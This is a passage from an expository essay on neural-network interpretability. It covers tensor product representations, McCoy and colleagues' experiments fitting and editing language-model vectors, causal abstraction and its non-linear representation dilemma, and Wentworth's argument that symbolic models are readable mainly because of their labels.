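$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats})$$

Adding word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. The sum contains information about which words occur, but not about which animal does the chasing. Cognitive scientists call the question of how a network can attach each piece of information to its position the binding problem. A dictionary whose entries stand only for words has the same defect.

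One remedy is a separate entry for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way because they would have to learn too many entries. With 10,000 nouns and 20 grammatical positions, for example, a model would need 200,000 entries. The entries would also have nothing in common, so a researcher who could recognise cats as the subject would have to learn separately to recognise them as the object.

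### Multiplying a word by its position

The tensor product representation, which Smolensky set out in full in 1990, builds the combinations by multiplication instead. It treats a structure as a set of roles, which are positions such as "subject" or "second item", and fillers, which are the things that occupy them. Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role has a vector $r$. Their tensor product, $f \otimes r$, is a table of every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure. McCoy and colleagues add a linear transformation, which gives the formula

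$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that turns the summed table into a vector of the size the network uses, and $b$ is a fixed vector.

Take a list of two letters and leave out $W$ and $b$. Let the letter Q be (1, 2), the letter M be (3, 1), the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (1, 1). The list Q M is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

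and the list M Q is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 3 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Recovering the first letter requires a vector whose dot product with "first" is 1 and with "second" is 0. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Its dot products with the rows of the table for Q M are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, the entries of Q. For M Q, they are 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, the entries of M. The vector (0, 1) recovers the second letter in the same way.

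Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than entries in a role vector, the role vectors cannot all be independent, and the filler recovered for one position may be mixed with fillers from other positions. Using the wrong vector for recovery also mixes fillers. For example, using (1, 0), the vector for "first" itself, on the table for Q M gives (4, 3), the sum of Q and M.

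Q adds 1, 0, 2, 0 to the sum when it comes first and 1, 1, 2, 2 when it comes second. The cosine similarity of these two patterns is about 0.71. If the role vectors were perpendicular, the similarity would be 0, as it was for coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree in the earlier illustration, but the procedure would still recover Q from both places. So a constituent can depend on its context and still be readable with a fixed decoder, provided the reader knows the role vectors.

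The matrix $W$ can stretch and rotate the table so that no single number corresponds to a letter or a position. A vector with this structure may therefore look like random decimals to a person, even though the next layer of a network can easily undo the transformation.

### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

Designers can build symbol structures into a network. McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks develop them through training. They began with ten small recurrent networks trained to read a list of up to six letters, one letter at a time, and write it in reverse. The first half of each network compresses the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and the second half writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten networks reversed every test list correctly, so the vector had to contain both the letters and their order.

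The method has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vector for the same list.
2. For new lists, they compute the vector from the formula and give it to the second half of the network in place of the real one.
3. They count how often the network still produces the whole reversed list.

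The formula could easily have failed, because it imposes constraints that a network need not satisfy. If roles are positions counted from the left, for instance, changing the first letter from Q to V must add the same vector whatever letters follow. The results depended heavily on the choice of roles.

| Roles | Role of Q in the list Q M Z | Number of roles | Result for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
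| Two-way position | first from the left, third from the right | 21 | at least 99.98% in all ten networks |
| Position from the right | third from the right | 6 | nearly as good |
| Position from the left | first from the left | 6 | poor |
| Neighbours | between the start of the list and M | 729 | worse than two-way |
| No positions | present | 1 | poor |

Counting positions from the right suits reversal because the network must produce the last letter first. Adding a letter to the end of the list changes Q's two-way role, so Q's pattern depends on the length of the list as well as on the letters before it. The neighbour scheme did worse than two-way positions despite having far more adjustable numbers, so flexibility alone does not explain why two-way positions succeeded.

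McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. With two-way positions, the average was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve settings and 0.973 in the other. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which does not require the original order. The scheme without positions worked reasonably well for this task, so the method can detect when a network makes little use of order.

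A formula that fits well contains the information the network uses, but it may contain more. For example, two-way roles would also fit a network that tracked positions only from the left. The method therefore cannot identify a network's exact roles unless researchers remove whatever the fit does not need.

### Sentences in language models

A language model represents a sentence with many vectors, one for each token at each layer. McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence is available, in seven models with public parameters. They trained a new network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave it the formula's vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the network reconstructed every sentence from either vector.

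For more varied sentences, two-way word positions fitted much better than grammatical roles. This was true even when the new network had to output a grammatical tree, so the vector at the full stop seems to store mainly word order. These experiments cannot show what the language model itself uses, because a separate network read the vectors.

Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the variance in the vectors the formula explains. For sentences with one fixed pattern, it explained over 90% in embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in one vector. For three language models, they could say only that it explained over 60%, so it may leave up to 40% of the variance in those models' vectors unexplained.

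They also constructed probes for the subject, the verb and the object from one fitted formula, instead of training each separately. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. Subject and object probes may therefore work by finding the same filler vector in two roles, a connection that separately trained probes do not reveal. In some small recurrent networks, both kinds of probe did badly at certain positions, but the network still produced almost perfect output from the formula's vectors, so the structure may be present even where a linear probe fails.

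McCoy and colleagues then tested whether a language model can use the formula's vectors in place of its own. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They replaced the model's vectors with the formula's at every layer, for all input that varied between examples, and the model produced the answer. On every task, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy.

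This required much more elaborate roles, because each token's vector also had to contain the earlier tokens. A typical role was "subject noun, as represented at the verb". For each task, the researchers wrote a procedure that analyses the sentence or program and assigns these roles before the formula builds any vector. The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can work from vectors made of these parts, but not that it does the same analysis itself.

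The formula is short, but with 100 numbers for each filler and 50 for each role, $W$ has 5,000 × 2,880 fitted entries, or 14.4 million, at each layer. A person would need a computer to apply it. The formula is still much more useful than a table of complete inputs, because the same numbers cover every sentence or program in a task, including ones absent from the fitting data.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

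Editing the model's own vectors gives better evidence about what they contain. In the formula, each vector is a sum of parts, so a researcher can swap one part for another. To change Q M Z to Q M U, they subtract the formula's part for Z in third place from the network's real vector and add the part for U in third place. These edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks.

The same method can move a word. To move "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract it as the subject's adjective and add it as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In a task that required changing a sentence's tense, moving adjectives from the object to the subject worked 98.0 per cent of the time. Moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89.2 per cent of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of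 edit across the six tasks was 90.3 per cent.

Perhaps these edits only change a word's place in the sequence. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both moved "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" became "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" became "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

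If only word order mattered, each edit should also have worked on the other sentence. In the tests with prepositional phrases, swapped edits succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, compared with at least 94 per cent for the correct ones. The results were less clear for relative clauses such as "who the professor stops", where one swapped edit still worked 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore contain grammatical structure, partly mixed with word order.

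The researchers also tried editing only the vectors at the words they were changing. This was usually enough to replace one word with another, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often unless they also edited the vectors at other tokens. Someone reading the model can identify a word by looking in one place, but its role depends on information spread across the input.

### Combinations missing from the fitting data

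A close fit does not prove that a network combines fillers and roles by a rule. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial encoder that assigns a separate random vector to each pair of letter and position. The encoder has no such rule, but the formula still fitted it well because $W$ can act as a table with a separate row for each pair if the filler and role vectors have enough entries.

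To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula to examples that never included certain pairs, such as C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained them. The formula failed completely for the artificial encoder but succeeded for an encoder built from tensor products.

They compared the results with a demanding version of chance, in which the formula places every familiar pair correctly and then puts the remaining letters into the remaining positions at random. With $n$ unfamiliar pairs, the probability of getting everything right is $1/n!$, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/120 for five. Almost all the trained networks clearly beat this baseline. In three language models, the formula reached 86 to 90 per cent accuracy with five unfamiliar pairs, on the examples used for tuning. Accuracy in these models was zero without a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use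 fewer dimensions. The penalty makes it harder for $W$ to act as a table.

Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. On the tuning examples, the formula was right 43 per cent of the time with two unfamiliar pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from random placement. The formula's close fit on ordinary arithmetic problems is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS combines numbers and positions by a rule.

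McCoy and colleagues removed these pairs only from the data used to fit the formula, not from the networks' training data. A network may combine words systematically in the combinations it was trained on and still fail on new ones. McCoy's team cites a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Someone who correctly decodes "hedgehog" from a network's vectors in every familiar sentence could therefore be wrong to expect the network to handle the word in a new position.

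### Number variables with graded values

In these experiments each filler is either present or absent, but variables in a network can also be graded. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks on a matching task. After receiving 1 to 20 tokens of one kind, the network had to produce the same number of response tokens and then stop. The training data contained no words or symbols for numbers.

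A simple program for this task keeps one count, which rises with each token read and falls with each response. The task ends when the count reaches zero. The researchers looked for a part of the recurrent networks' state that acts as this count. They copied that part from one run into another and checked whether the network then gave the number of responses the new count required. This worked well for networks whose input and response tokens differed. In one network, two individual neurons visibly rose and fell with the count, but copying both gave the right behaviour only about 40 per cent of the time, because the count was represented by a combination of neurons and not by those two alone.

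In an ordinary program, replacing a count of 3 with 17 is as reliable as replacing it with 4. In the networks, replacement succeeded less often when the counts were large and when the old and new counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "symbol-like". Part of the pattern may come from the networks having more practice with small counts, since counting to 17 requires passing through 3. Small counts were also more common in the data used to find the variable.

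Shallow transformers solved the same task without a running count. They recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens at each step. Although their answers were right, they did not use the program's count, which a researcher might have expected to find in the latest vector.

### How a language model finds who loves pie

Language models also have to bind entities to their attributes when a text introduces new facts. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" only if it has linked Ann to pie. Earlier research suggested that models do this by position, finding that pie belongs to the second pair and then retrieving the name in that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this account fails for longer lists.

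Their test uses two texts. The original pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the original. The model's answer then depends on what information the vector carries.

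| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| None of these | tea |

In a longer version of the test, each list had 20 groups of three linked items instead of pairs. Position controlled the answer of a small Gemma model at the beginning and end of these lists. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and the pointer and the item named in the question mattered more. Answers that none of the three predicted tended to come from groups near the position indicated by the copied vector. This may be because neighbouring positions in the middle have similar role vectors, which would let fillers leak between them, but that is only a guess.

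Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A model of the process that combines all three kinds of information reached 95 per cent agreement with the language models' predicted probabilities. The rule for reading the binding is therefore still short, but more complicated than looking up a name in a table. Tests on only two or three pairs would have made the positional rule seem more reliable than it is.

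### What remains of Smolensky's 1988 claim

These results are evidence against premise 2 as a general statement about neural networks, because some networks have parts whose patterns vary by a usable rule, and changing those parts changes behaviour in the expected way. The results also narrow, but do not overturn, Smolensky's 1988 claim that symbolic descriptions of a network are approximate, and only roughly accurate for fluent skills such as language. When GPT-OSS turns an active sentence into a passive one, a description in terms of subjects, verbs and objects is much more accurate than that.

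McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems closely but not exactly. One of their reasons is that about one edit in ten fails, and errors at that rate would soon add up over a long computation.

Another reason comes from the complex sentences, where the network trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71 per cent of the time when given the real vectors and 96 per cent when given the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors are a noisy version of an exact structure. The reconstruction network was not trained on the formula's vectors, so its success with them suggests that the real vectors share their structure. Some improvement is unsurprising, though, because the formula starts from the correct words and positions and can restore details that the real vector has lost.

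The evidence also comes from favourable cases, because a short conventional program could do every task McCoy and colleagues studied, and they knew in advance which roles to look for. They leave open how well the approach works on ordinary text, where meaning often depends on degrees of similarity as well as on structure. They also fitted a separate formula for each task, so the results do not show that "spy" has the same filler vector in a grammar exercise and in a long conversation. The truth probes in the previous section failed after this kind of change in context.

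Even where the formula fits, it describes only the vectors at each layer. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to studying the structure of a finished feather, not how feathers grow. For the list-reversal program, the formula gives the contents of `result` after each pass, but not line 3, which produces them.

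## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

Two programs can store the same values and do different things with them, so knowing what a network's vectors contain does not reveal its procedure. To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher has to test the steps as well as what the vectors contain. The most developed test comes from causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables and changing the corresponding parts of the network have matching effects, under a stated mapping between the two.

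### Swapping one value between two runs

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute v = a + b and then output v + c, or it might compute w = b + c and then output a + w. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so ordinary test questions cannot show which of them the network uses, if either.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the algorithms. As *PLOT* (2026) explains, it starts from one input, the base, replaces a single variable with the value it has on another input, the source, and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 1, 0).

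| Variable swapped | Value on base | Value on source | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = a + b | 3 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| w = b + c | 5 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the network follows the first algorithm, some part of its activations should hold v. Copying that part from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer from 6 to 8.

The part that holds v need not be a neuron. Suppose one layer has two neurons with the values

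$$n_1 = 0.6v - 0.8c \qquad n_2 = 0.8v + 0.6c$$

and the later layers output −0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂, which equals v + c. The neurons hold (−0.6, 4.2) on the base and (3, 4) on the source. Copying only the first neuron gives an answer of 5.28, and copying only the second gives 5.72. But a researcher can rotate the two values back into v and c, replace the base's v of 3 with the source's 5, and reverse the rotation. The neurons then hold (0.6, 5.8), and the network answers 8.

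Researchers call such a reversible conversion an alignment map. The usual way to find one is distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation until swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the predicted output after a swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score depends only on the algorithm's output, not on its variables or structure.

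*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success for this method on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For two circles followed by two squares, the correct answer is yes because both pairs match. For two circles followed by a square and a star, it is no because only the first pair matches. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these two results in separate sets of neurons in a trained network, but did find them after rotating the network's activation space.

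### Why an unrestricted mapping can match anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is for finite texts.
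2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the correct answer to every input.

The adding network can illustrate how the proof builds the map. Each input gets a code number, say 17 for (1, 2, 3) and 42 for (4, 1, 0). The map converts the base's activations into (17, 17) and the source's into (42, 42), so each new coordinate identifies the whole input. The first coordinate can then stand for v, because the list of codes is enough to work out that v is 3 for code 17 and 5 for code 42.

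Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (42, 17), a combination that no input produces, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation vector. The algorithm's answer for this pair is 8, so the person building the map chooses a vector that makes the network output 8. Condition 3 guarantees that such vectors exist, and there are enough for every combination to have its own.

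The same method works for the other algorithm, with a vector that makes the network output 2. Both algorithms then score 100 per cent on the same network. Whoever filled in the map did the addition that the test was meant to detect. The network only kept its inputs distinct and turned the chosen vectors into answers.

Philosophers discussed a simpler version of this problem decades ago. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes John Searle's thesis that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Chalmers replied that the object's parts must affect one another as the program's parts do. According to Geiger and colleagues, the new theorem is a stronger challenge because it applies even to causal accounts like Chalmers's. The swaps do have the predicted effects, so the problem comes from being free to choose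 any mapping.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: maps that left the neurons as they were, linear maps equivalent to rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated nonlinear functions.

On hierarchical equality, the linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier ones. A researcher using only these maps might conclude that the network had merged its two judgements by that layer. The nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, which removes the evidence for that conclusion. In untrained networks with random parameters, the most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a task with only two possible answers.

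The second task was indirect object identification. After a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The team tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100 per cent.

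This result goes beyond the theorem, because an untrained model does not meet condition 5. It is possible because every scored trial includes a swap, so the map always has a chance to change the activations to values that produce the right name.

The largest Pythia model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect before, during and after this change. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own performance. These results may mean that training gave the model the variable in a form that a simple map can find. Sutter and colleagues also leaned towards linear maps, but could not justify this preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they too may compute part of the answer.

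Every kind of map, including the nonlinear ones, stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from that copy. Further tests suggested that the object's identity was present in the activations but that the map was too small to use it. A flexible map's score, whether 100 per cent or low, therefore does not show whether the network uses the algorithm.

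### One multiplication, two interpretations

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while those who allow any map can match a network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and context-dependent codes are a clear case of it.

Suppose the network with the truth code y = t × s from the earlier example reports whether a statement is true. Copying y from source to base gives the predicted answer when both statements come from the same context, and the opposite answer otherwise. If half the pairs mix contexts, the accuracy is 50 per cent. Mapping (y, s) to (y × s, s) recovers t in both contexts and raises the accuracy to 100 per cent. This map is short and fixed, and it seems to reflect something real about the network.

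Suppose a network for the equality task receives two objects, p and q, each either +1 or −1, so that they match when their product is +1. An early layer holds only p and q, and the next layer compares them. A map that replaces (p, q) with (p × q, q) produces a variable for "these match" in the early layer. When a researcher swaps that variable's value and reverses the map, p changes so that the later comparison gives the predicted result. The accuracy is again 100 per cent, even though the network does not compare the objects until the next layer.

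The two maps are the same function, but the map recovered a value of t that the network had already computed in the truth code, while it made the comparison itself in the equality task. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the map or its accuracy, and so has to find out what the earlier layers computed.

The theorem bears on premise 3 of the argument against reading networks like programs, which says that a decoder able to cope with every context would have to do the network's computation. The theorem shows that such a decoder can do that computation, but not that it must. The premise is not true in general, because the truth code needs only one multiplication to decode, and the tensor product formula matched networks with a tightly constrained map. But the theorem does rule out one easy way of refuting the premise. If someone trained a flexible decoder that recovered the facts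 about chakras after the conversation that reversed the truth probe, its success alone would not show that the model still represented those facts in a usable form.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The simplest reply to the theorem is to restrict the map. Restricting it to linear functions is partly justified because later layers can easily use linearly available information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but they cited small recurrent networks that do, using a vector's direction for a symbol and its length for the symbol's position. Linear maps would miss such codes.

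It would also accept some variables that the network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. Suppose an engineer gives a language model an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject, −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine, and connects it to nothing later in the model. A second direction controls the verb: negative values produce "is" and positive ones produce "are". "The man" has the vector (−2, −1) and "the woman" has (2, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

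A rotation can pick out the diagonal between the two directions. Copying the woman's value along this diagonal into the man's run adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". The verb changes because the map takes the gender from a neuron that the model never uses and shifts the value along the direction that controls the verb. The experiment therefore appears to show that the model chooses between singular and plural verbs by gender, even though it doesn't.

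*Parasite Features* reports the same effect in unmodified models. The team matched the absurd rule from gender to verb number to Pythia-1B, and also tested a rule that a researcher might well believe, about carrying the one in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B answers 91 to 27 + 64, which requires a carry. If the model follows this rule, swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Its success looked like evidence for an algorithm already proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods.

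The team then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly depended on them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The geometry supported the same conclusion. In a genuine case, where singular and plural subjects determine the verb, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

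Right angles are only a warning sign. *Parasite Features* describes an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected to interventions that exploit directions with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly along such directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a different restriction, using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. This should make it harder to turn a small difference between inputs into a large change in output. But it cannot be a complete solution, because the false rule about gender worked with a rotation, and rotations never lengthen a vector.

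### Trying the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They keep a minimal notion of implementation, under which every network may implement every algorithm, but argue that some of these implementation claims explain nothing. In their view, an explanation should also predict what happens on inputs that were not used to build the map. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by judging whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the child's internal state represented, at best, sameness among a limited set of things.

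This requirement rules out the lookup map in the proof, which has no output for an input that is not on its list. The trained maps met it only partly in the name task. They worked on new examples built from familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names absent from their training data. A map that had found how the model represents the order of the names should not depend on which names are used.

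The results for linear maps are more encouraging. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and changing the currency should not affect its answer.

The choice of inputs can make a false explanation look exact. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, considers a system whose output depends on the first of two inputs, tested only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Because the inputs always match, an algorithm in which the output depends on the second input can also satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, but it predicts the wrong output when the inputs differ. As with the robust truth probe, generalisation supports a mapping only for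 the kinds of variation tested.

Testing the map on an untrained network is an easy additional check. If a map reaches 100 per cent on a model with random parameters, the same score on a trained model is not evidence of what training produced. This check rules out the most complex maps in the name task. It would probably miss the false carry variable, because that map used directions that are likely to exist only in a trained model. Removing the supposed variable, as the team did with Llama, is a better test in that case.

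### Several algorithms for one network

The remaining reply is to accept that a network may have more than one correct description. An adding network can keep a, b and c in three separate neurons and sum them in a single step. Both algorithms pass the test on this network, each using only a rotation, even though the network never computes v or w.

| Variable swapped | Change to the base vector (1, 2, 3) | New vector | Output |
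|---|---|---|---|
| v = a + b, from 3 to 5 | add 1 to a and to b | (2, 3, 3) | 8 |
| w = b + c, from 5 to 1 | subtract 2 from b and from c | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

Both descriptions predict every answer and the effect of every swap for any numbers, so no test on new inputs could favour one over the other. Either is good enough for controlling the network, but both are wrong about the order of its steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets the standard that an explanation should match a model's intermediate activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. That standard would favour a description in which the network computes the sum in one step.

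Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match one network and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) built on this result by varying seven defensible choices in the search for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they differed in more than wording, unlike the two accounts of addition. An auditor who filed one of these circuits as evidence about a model would be reporting partly on the choices behind the analysis.

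One response is to ask for more than matching behaviour. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires each concept to have its own block of coordinates, so that changing the block corresponds to changing the concept. But the map in the theorem's proof also gives every variable its own coordinate, so such a requirement helps only if something else limits how the coordinates are formed.

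A limit could be based on the length of the map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, arguing that a good explanation is much shorter than the observations it accounts for, though they add that a short description is not always intelligible. On this view, a researcher should count the length of the map along with the length of the algorithm. For 1,000 inputs, the lookup map needs a separate entry for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs. The rotation in the two-neuron adding network needs only one angle, however many inputs there are.

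Measuring the length of a decoder's description makes premise 3 precise. A decoder does too much of the computation itself when its description is as long as a description of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The lookup map clearly fails this standard. However, the standard cannot distinguish the two uses of multiplication, because recovering t from the truth code takes exactly as long to describe as comparing two objects in place of the network.

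## Would a symbolic system of the same ability be easier to read?

The argument against reading networks like programs compares large, trained networks with readable symbolic systems that are mostly small or built by hand. A fair comparison would need a symbolic system that can do what a language model does, and nobody has built one. We can still ask what makes the familiar symbolic systems readable, and whether a system as large as a language model could keep those features.

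### Rain, sprinklers and random strings

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that logical and causal models look readable largely because people trust the names on their variables. His example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery.

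```
season → sprinkler → wet → slippery
season → rain → wet
```

Wentworth then replaces the names with random strings, for example:

```
qv7 → m2x → t9k → b4e
qv7 → h8r → t9k
```

Renaming the variables does not change the mathematics. If the original model gives a 90 per cent chance of a wet sidewalk when only the sprinkler has run, the renamed one gives a 90 per cent chance of t9k when only m2x is true. Wentworth suggests that the same diagram could also describe how the season might affect room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's productivity. A wrong label would not change any of the model's calculations, so the label "sprinkler" is no evidence that the variable tracks sprinklers.

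For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal variables to things in the world. Someone who finds a variable named "tree" has to check that it really represents trees, just as they would for a neuron that seems to detect them. Wentworth adds that networks may even have an advantage, because the lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't know what the variables represent.

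After the renaming, a reader can still tell that forcing m2x to be true would not change h8r, and that qv7 affects b4e only through t9k. But the reader can't tell that t9k is about water, even though t9k means the same thing whatever values the other variables have. Stable meanings are therefore not enough to make a system readable. This is compatible with premise 1 of the argument, which is only that a reader needs parts whose meanings are stable or vary by a short rule.

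Many replies to the post accept its point about labels but object to its title. One commenter compares a hypothetical probabilistic model with a network that solves the same problem. If the model has 5 unlabelled parameters and the network has 5,000, the model is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can interpret neither. The commenter proposes a weaker title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

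Another reply was that structure built in by designers makes a system easier to understand. If researchers discovered that a network works by running a known inference algorithm on a large causal diagram, that would be great progress, even if nobody knew what the diagram's variables stood for. Anyone who builds a system as a causal diagram knows this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument, but answered that a network, like a causal diagram, already limits which parts can affect each other directly.

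A third commenter thinks that neural networks are hard to read mainly because they are learned. People can build a readable network by hand if they choose the meaning of each neuron in advance, but a causal model learned from data would have no chosen meanings, just like a learned network. In another exchange, two participants agreed that learned probabilistic models differ from networks mostly in degree, although the difference might be large.

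A researcher who works on probabilistic programming was more optimistic about learned symbolic programs. The discussion also included examples of large symbolic models that are useful and fairly readable, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms images, though perhaps no single person understands all of either one. The opposing view was that a learned model of the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to the intuitions of a physicist, might be a billion times more complicated than the symbolic models programs can learn today. Unity and RenderMan are good evidence that people can read very large systems if they name the parts as they build them, but little evidence that people could read a system of that size that nobody designed.

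### Four obstacles to reading

The debate about labels mixes together several reasons why a system might be hard to read:

- size: the system has more parts than people have time to examine
- missing labels: nobody has recorded what the parts stand for
- dense interaction: the effect of each part depends on a great many others
- context-dependent meaning: what a part stands for changes with its surroundings

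Machine code, the form in which a processor runs a compiled program, shows that size and missing labels alone can stop a reader from understanding a program. Here is a simplified fragment, with abbreviations in place of the numbers a processor would use.

```
load  r1, [4096]
load  r2, [4104]
mul   r1, r2
add   r1, 50
div   r1, 100
store r1, [4112]
```

The first two lines copy numbers from memory into r1 and r2, which are storage slots in the processor. The code then multiplies the numbers, adds 50, divides by 100 and drops any remainder. With 1,999 and 20, it computes 40,030 ÷ 100 and stores 400. A careful reader can work out that the code takes a percentage and rounds it to the nearest whole number, but not whether the result is a sales tax, a tip or a commission. The reader has to find out where the number at address 4096 comes from to know that.

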